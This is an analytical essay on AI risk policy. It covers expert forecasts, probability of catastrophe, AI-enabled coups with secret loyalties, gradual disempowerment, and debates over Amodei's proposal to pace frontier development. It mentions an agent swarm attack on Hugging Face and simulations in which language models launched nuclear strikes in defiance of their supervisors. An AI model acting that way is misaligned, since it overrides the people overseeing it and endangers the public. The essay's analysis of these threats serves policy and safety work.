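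Even a well-designed survey can mislead people about what experts think. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts on its panel what share of them would say in 2030 that "rapid" AI progress best described events. The average answer was 23 per cent. *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel, originally reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030. But an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23 per cent of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the report after a reader pointed out the error.

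### Putting a number on catastrophe

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe vary even more than estimates of dates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median chance of 5 per cent, and a mean of 16.2 per cent, that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very high probabilities. The audience at a Harvard event averaged about 50 per cent on a similar question before the discussion, though people who attend such events are probably more worried than most.

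*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) also gives about a 50 per cent chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone. By contrast, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI systems put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5 per cent by 2030 and under 5 per cent by 2050.

Gunitsky objects that giving such percentages confuses risk with uncertainty. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned down. There is no record of civilisations that built superintelligence, so nobody can calculate the odds, and a figure such as 10 per cent creates an "illusion of precision". Gunitsky accepts that percentages can express how confident people are, as long as nobody mistakes them for calculated odds like those of a lottery.

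Past predictions of doom are another reason for caution. John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, recalls that the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. No such war has followed, which shows that distinguished people can be far too sure of disaster. The absence of war is weaker evidence that the risk was low, because the world may have been lucky.

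The usual reply to Gunitsky is that governments must decide anyway. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) accepts that nobody can find an objective probability of catastrophe, but argues that experts' subjective estimates should still inform policy. A government that does nothing also relies on an estimate, because it treats the danger as too small to justify action.

Policymakers may not need a precise estimate of the probability to make a decision. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion and $10 billion of preparation would halve its probability. The preparation is worth its cost if the probability is above 0.4 per cent, so people who put it at 5 per cent and people who put it at 50 per cent should both support it. If a pause in AI development had the same benefit but cost $500 billion, it would be worthwhile only above 20 per cent, and the two groups would disagree. Gunitsky's objection is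 therefore stronger against expensive policies than against cheap ones.

Estimates of how much a policy helps can be just as uncertain. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers calculates that reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody can measure whether a particular research project achieves that reduction or none.

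Harford describes a partial way round the lack of data. The AI forecasters in the project involving the researcher Philip Tetlock also answer questions about smaller disasters, such as AI causing a thousand deaths. These happen often enough, or soon enough, for researchers to score the forecasts. The scores would show which forecasters deserve attention on accidents and misuse, but might not show who can predict an AI takeover, which might happen in a completely different way.

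### Whether the 2019 order still holds

Authoritarian control is already a present danger, because governments use AI for surveillance and censorship. The timing of widespread job displacement depends on how fast employers adopt AI as well as on what it can do. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* says that disruption of the workforce has "moved from prediction to reality", starting with young workers. That goes somewhat beyond the payroll evidence, which shows fewer young people in exposed jobs but no general fall in employment. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects large technology companies to keep hiring few beginners, which would prolong the present weakness in hiring rather than begin a collapse. Even if Legg is right about AGI by 2028, hospitals, banks and call centres in most countries would need time to adopt it.

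Slow adoption offers much less protection against a sudden loss of control. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that a company can lose control of an AI that no customer has ever used. AI can also speed up AI research as soon as a single laboratory adopts it. But a gradual loss of control would first require governments and firms to become dependent on AI, so anything that slows adoption would slow it too.

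Wright was therefore right about which danger would come first, but his order for the other two is now doubtful. A sudden loss of control could come before mass unemployment because it requires a dangerous capability in only one place, while mass unemployment requires changes at millions of workplaces. Loss of control probably still requires AI more capable than today's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But if the necessary systems are only a generation or two away, loss of control has become a medium-term danger.

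### How much time governments have

The sooner a danger arrives, the fewer kinds of preparation can be finished in time. In 1961 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. A treaty on advanced AI that took as long would be ready around 2035, well before Erdil's median date but years after Legg's and Hassabis's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that slow progress would let states and societies adapt, while an intelligence explosion might not.

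Governments that take the early dates seriously would have to rely mostly on institutions and powers they already have. They could practise running essential services without AI, agree with rival governments on whom to call if a system escapes, and require companies to report incidents. A government that accepted Erdil's forecast would also have reason to take these steps, since the forecast includes a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. To help displaced workers, governments can expand unemployment benefits within months, while new training colleges take years to set up.

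Faster progress also leaves less time to act on a warning. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. It published that view in early November, 16 weeks later. If AI is improving at twice its earlier pace, it advanced as much in those 16 weeks as it would once have done in more than seven months.

*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* argues that nobody may know the date until it is too late, so governments must be able to act "from a position of uncertainty". They could do this by tying rules to what AI can do instead of to a date. For example, a law could require outside inspection once models can carry out most AI research without help. Such a law would impose little burden if AGI took until 2047 and would still apply if it arrived in 2028.

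But someone would have to notice when models reached that point. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure. Segal notes that the leading companies understand their models better than regulators do, so a government without its own evaluators might learn from a company that models had passed the threshold.

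## Whether the three dangers feed one another

Wright treated labour displacement, authoritarian control and loss of control separately because each needed its own policies. Some later writers describe them as parts of one process, in which AI makes people less useful, rulers then stop listening to them, and eventually no human is in control. If they are right, policymakers who deal with one danger at a time could miss how each makes the next more likely.

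### Rulers who no longer need their citizens

Governments depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight, so people can put pressure on a government by refusing. Suppose a state gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages and workers' spending. A long general strike would ruin it. If AI did most of the work and that share fell to 20 per cent, the ruler could wait for the strikers to give up.

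Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called this danger the "intelligence curse" in a 2025 essay series. The name comes from the "resource curse", the theory that oil harms the countries that have it. A government funded by oil can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say, and can spend oil revenue on favours and police.

The political scientist Michael Ross tested the theory in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. States that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, and not only in the Middle East. But, as with digital repression, other differences between countries may explain the link. For example, a badly governed state may depend on oil because it has failed to develop other industries.

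Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed the same countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested that countries became less so.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that looking at the long period as a whole hid a turning point in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the income from oil. Governments then nationalised the industry, and from about that time oil does seem to have made autocracies less likely to become democratic. The dispute continues, but this reply is plausible, and it suggests that oil's political effect depends on who collects the income.

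Private companies own most AI, and most of the leading ones are in the United States or China. A government that taxed them heavily would depend less on its citizens but more on the companies. Most other governments would have no such revenue, so few states could fund themselves from AI as Saudi Arabia does from oil.

Oil also seems more likely to preserve autocracies than to destroy democracies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The analogy therefore gives some reason to expect AI revenue to help existing autocrats, but much less reason to expect it to turn rich democracies into dictatorships.

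The analogy with oil states understates the danger in one respect. Oil revenue replaces taxes, but an oil state still needs soldiers, police and clerks, and AI might replace many of them as well. No past ruler has been able to do without taxpayers and staff at the same time, so the record of oil states cannot show what would happen if one could.

People can also have political influence without being useful to the state. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work and no fighting, yet politicians court them because they vote. As long as elections decide who governs, people without jobs can also protect themselves by voting. For the argument to hold, rulers must also stop holding fair elections because they no longer fear the consequences. No large state has yet lost enough jobs to AI to test this.

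### Coups without soldiers

A leader who wants to seize power illegally has always needed help. In August 1991 Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, parliament voted it down within hours. The Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

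*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this safeguard. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group may no longer need people who might refuse. The paper describes three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace staff with AI that is openly loyal to one person. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that other people then trust. Or a few people, perhaps at an AI company, could have sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

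Replacing soldiers with AI could weaken a safeguard against plots. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 soldiers, and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, at least one will almost certainly do so. If 1,000 copies of one AI model replace them, the copies may all decide alike, and the chance that any of them raises the alarm could be as low as 1 per cent. Real soldiers watch one another and do not decide independently, so this example exaggerates the difference, but the difference is still likely to be large.

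Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, have auditors look for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most capable systems. The limited evidence on refusal is discouraging. The few agents that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face did not alert OpenAI, though agents with the usual safeguards might have done more.

An AI that overrides orders may not do so for good reasons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations by Xu and colleagues in which some language models launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands. A general who wants weapons that always obey can cite such results, but the leader of a coup would also want perfect obedience.

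This danger depends less on unemployment than the one in the oil analogy does. Someone planning a coup needs to replace only a few thousand people in particular posts, and could do that while everyone else still had a job. The danger also applies to democracies as much as to autocracies. Its closest connection is with loss of control, because a secret loyalty is a hidden goal that someone gave an AI system on purpose. The same tests might uncover both these goals and ones that arise by accident.

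### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues, who introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment, give the fullest account of the three dangers as a single process. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they observe that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because these systems cannot work without them. Firms need workers and customers, cultures need people to make and spread stories and ideas, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, there is less pressure on each system to respond to what people want.

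Changes in one system could weaken resistance in the others. Firms that profit from replacing workers could pay for lobbying against limits on AI. People who get most of their news and company from AI might come to see those limits as pointless. A government that depends on taxes from the same firms would hesitate to impose limits anyway. The paper argues that this could happen "without any single transformative advance in AI capabilities", and without any AI system seeking power.

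*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns a scenario of this kind into a flowchart. In it, capable AI comes into widespread use and displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford basic needs. The paper concludes that much of the prevention would have to happen after AI is deployed, by managing how society uses it and making sure people are provided for. The flowchart makes the scenario's assumptions easier to see, but it is not evidence that one step leads to the next.

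Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, reaches a similar conclusion from legal theory. Investors in AI are betting that human labour will lose value, which he calls an attempt to "short the future". Meanwhile, states build AI into their basic functions and lose the ability to hold it to account. Veitch thinks authoritarian governments are just as vulnerable as democratic ones, which would make AI a risky tool for autocrats who count on it to stay in power. However, his claim that law cannot govern autonomous AI goes too far. Courts can punish the company that runs a program even though they cannot punish the program itself, much as they can fine the owner of a dangerous dog.

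*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their power. That is a strong assumption, because AI companies need paying customers, reliable electricity and chips from a few very complicated factories. If millions of people could no longer afford to buy anything, or rioted, investment in AI might stop well before people had lost all their influence.

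Most people could lose influence without humanity losing control, if a few hundred shareholders owned the machines and could still direct them. The result would be an oligarchy, and the remedies would be familiar ones such as taxes, antitrust law and wider ownership. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that competition would push those owners to delegate their decisions too. Whether competition would do so depends on how much an owner loses by keeping the final say, which nobody has measured.

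People could also use AI to defend themselves. A system that faithfully served its user could warn that a new law would weaken voters, or help a union negotiate. This is a good reason to think people would notice a gradual loss of power, but a weaker reason to think they would stop it. Most governments have known about climate change for decades, yet each still has reasons to leave the expensive measures to others.

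### Remedies that get in each other's way

Conflicts between the remedies are easier to show than links between the dangers. Racing to keep authoritarian states from leading in AI may raise the risk of losing control of it, but slowing down may let them catch up. Strict government control of AI could stop dangerous projects but could also concentrate power.

Dario Amodei's writings contain both sides of the first conflict. In January 2026, Semafor summarised his position as a demand that democracies move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. During the year, he put increasing weight on care.

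The campaign to slow AI began with AI companies' staff. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that more than 1,100 of them signed a letter in July asking the US government for tools to slow AI if needed. Amodei (2026) took up the idea on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. After the Hugging Face attack, he feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

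Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Politicians were less keen. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said safety was the companies' responsibility. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told the companies to slow down without waiting for permission.

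Rivals who agree to slow down together may break competition law, though, because a safety agreement between the largest companies can look a lot like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would need the government's support. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, says that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power" and also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes.

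### Amodei's plan and Sacks's reply

Also on November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. The law would also impose a "speed limit" on AI that helps build its successors. According to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

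Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His plan therefore has to slow American companies without giving up their lead. Suppose an American company is 180 days ahead of a Chinese rival that never waits, and the two otherwise develop models at the same speed. If a 75-day wait delayed every new model by the full 75 days, the lead would disappear during the third generation. With a 14-day wait, it would last until the thirteenth. The real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

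Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) treats the gap between that wait and Amodei's own recommendation as a sign of the pressure that investors and competitors put on AI companies. Amodei said the wait might get longer. Anthropic had also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, and in that time found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

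In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Amodei's answer on China as saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei wants both tighter controls on chip exports and cooperation with Beijing on safety. These aims conflict, because export controls can preserve the lead that allows the United States to slow down, but may also convince China's leaders that the talk of safety is a pretext for keeping China behind.

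Even if China agreed to limits on AI, its compliance would be hard to check. Fujimoto and Benz note that a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. AI has no equivalent measurement that experts on both sides would accept as proof of what a model might do. Inspecting data centres could still help to enforce a limit on computing power, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei now prefers limits based on what models can do, because these reward companies for making models safer. Such limits would probably be harder to verify abroad than limits on computing power.

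Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry's leaders shape to suit themselves. He argued, as quoted by VandeHei and Allen, that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that small developers cannot. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $20 million would spend all of it. A law meant to prevent loss of control could then leave three or four companies in control of AI.

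How serious this is depends on whom the law covers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) says that Sacks objected to a threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations, about a hundredth of what leading models use. A higher threshold would spare most start-ups. It would also exempt smaller models that worry many safety advocates, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Kahn's *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a "DMV"* (2026) adds that many industries thrive under safety regulation, and that licensing does not have to lead to regulatory capture.

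Others distrust Amodei's motives for nearly the opposite reason. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it down. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. Sacks fears that the large companies will write the law, while Karpf fears that they will keep operating without one, but both worry about the same few companies having too much power.

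Giving the power to the government is also risky. Parekh describes two of Amodei's proposals together as something close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a training run even when no danger was imminent. A president could use that authority to punish an uncooperative company or favour a loyal one. The Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic suggests that this worry is plausible. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, and wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. These limits would help, but they might not restrain an administration that ignored the courts.

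A complete ban would require even more power. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) argues that a bill introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would mean comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computing. The title is exaggerated, since governments already control who may enrich uranium without becoming dictatorships. But computers are much more widely useful than uranium, so enforcing a ban would probably intrude on far more people.

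Independent evaluators inside AI companies come closest to helping against both loss of control and authoritarian control. They could check AI models for hidden goals and for secret loyalties to an executive or a president. For that to work, neither the company nor the White House should be able to choose the evaluators on its own.

None of this would help workers much. A call centre can replace its staff with models that already exist, so a 75-day wait for the next model would hardly delay that. Governments could protect more jobs by taxing or restricting the use of AI, but if Ding is right that national power comes from spreading a technology through the economy, this could weaken a country's position more than slower research would.

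### Reasons to keep the dangers apart

Each of the three dangers can occur without the others. Chinese police built their surveillance system while the country's factories still needed hundreds of millions of workers. A sudden loss of control could begin in one laboratory in a democracy with full employment. Mass unemployment might lead voters to demand higher taxes on AI companies while elections and human control remain intact.

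Even if one danger makes another more likely, removing the first may leave most of the second in place. Suppose AI has a 30 per cent chance of causing mass unemployment in a country, and the country has a 20 per cent chance of losing its democracy if that happens and a 10 per cent chance if employment holds up. The overall risk to democracy is 13 per cent. Preventing the unemployment would reduce it to 10 per cent, so a government that cared about democracy would still need to spend most of its effort on courts, elections and the police.

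Different people can act on each danger, too. Employers and finance ministries decide what happens to displaced workers, interior ministries and legislatures decide how police use data, and a handful of companies decide how to train the most capable models. An expert on unemployment benefits can offer little help in judging whether a model is hiding its goals. A theory that joins the three dangers can also draw attention away from problems that already exist. Fujimoto and Benz make this complaint about AI researchers who concentrate on superintelligence and neglect the systems that armed forces are buying now.

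Separate policies for the three dangers therefore make sense for most purposes, as long as governments check how each policy affects the other dangers. The exception is the state's own use of AI. When an interior ministry replaces its staff with AI, it cuts jobs, removes people who could refuse an illegal order, and comes to depend on a system it may not be able to correct. Keeping enough trained officials to run the ministry without AI would reduce all three dangers, but governments that feel threatened may be the least willing to accept the delay and expense.
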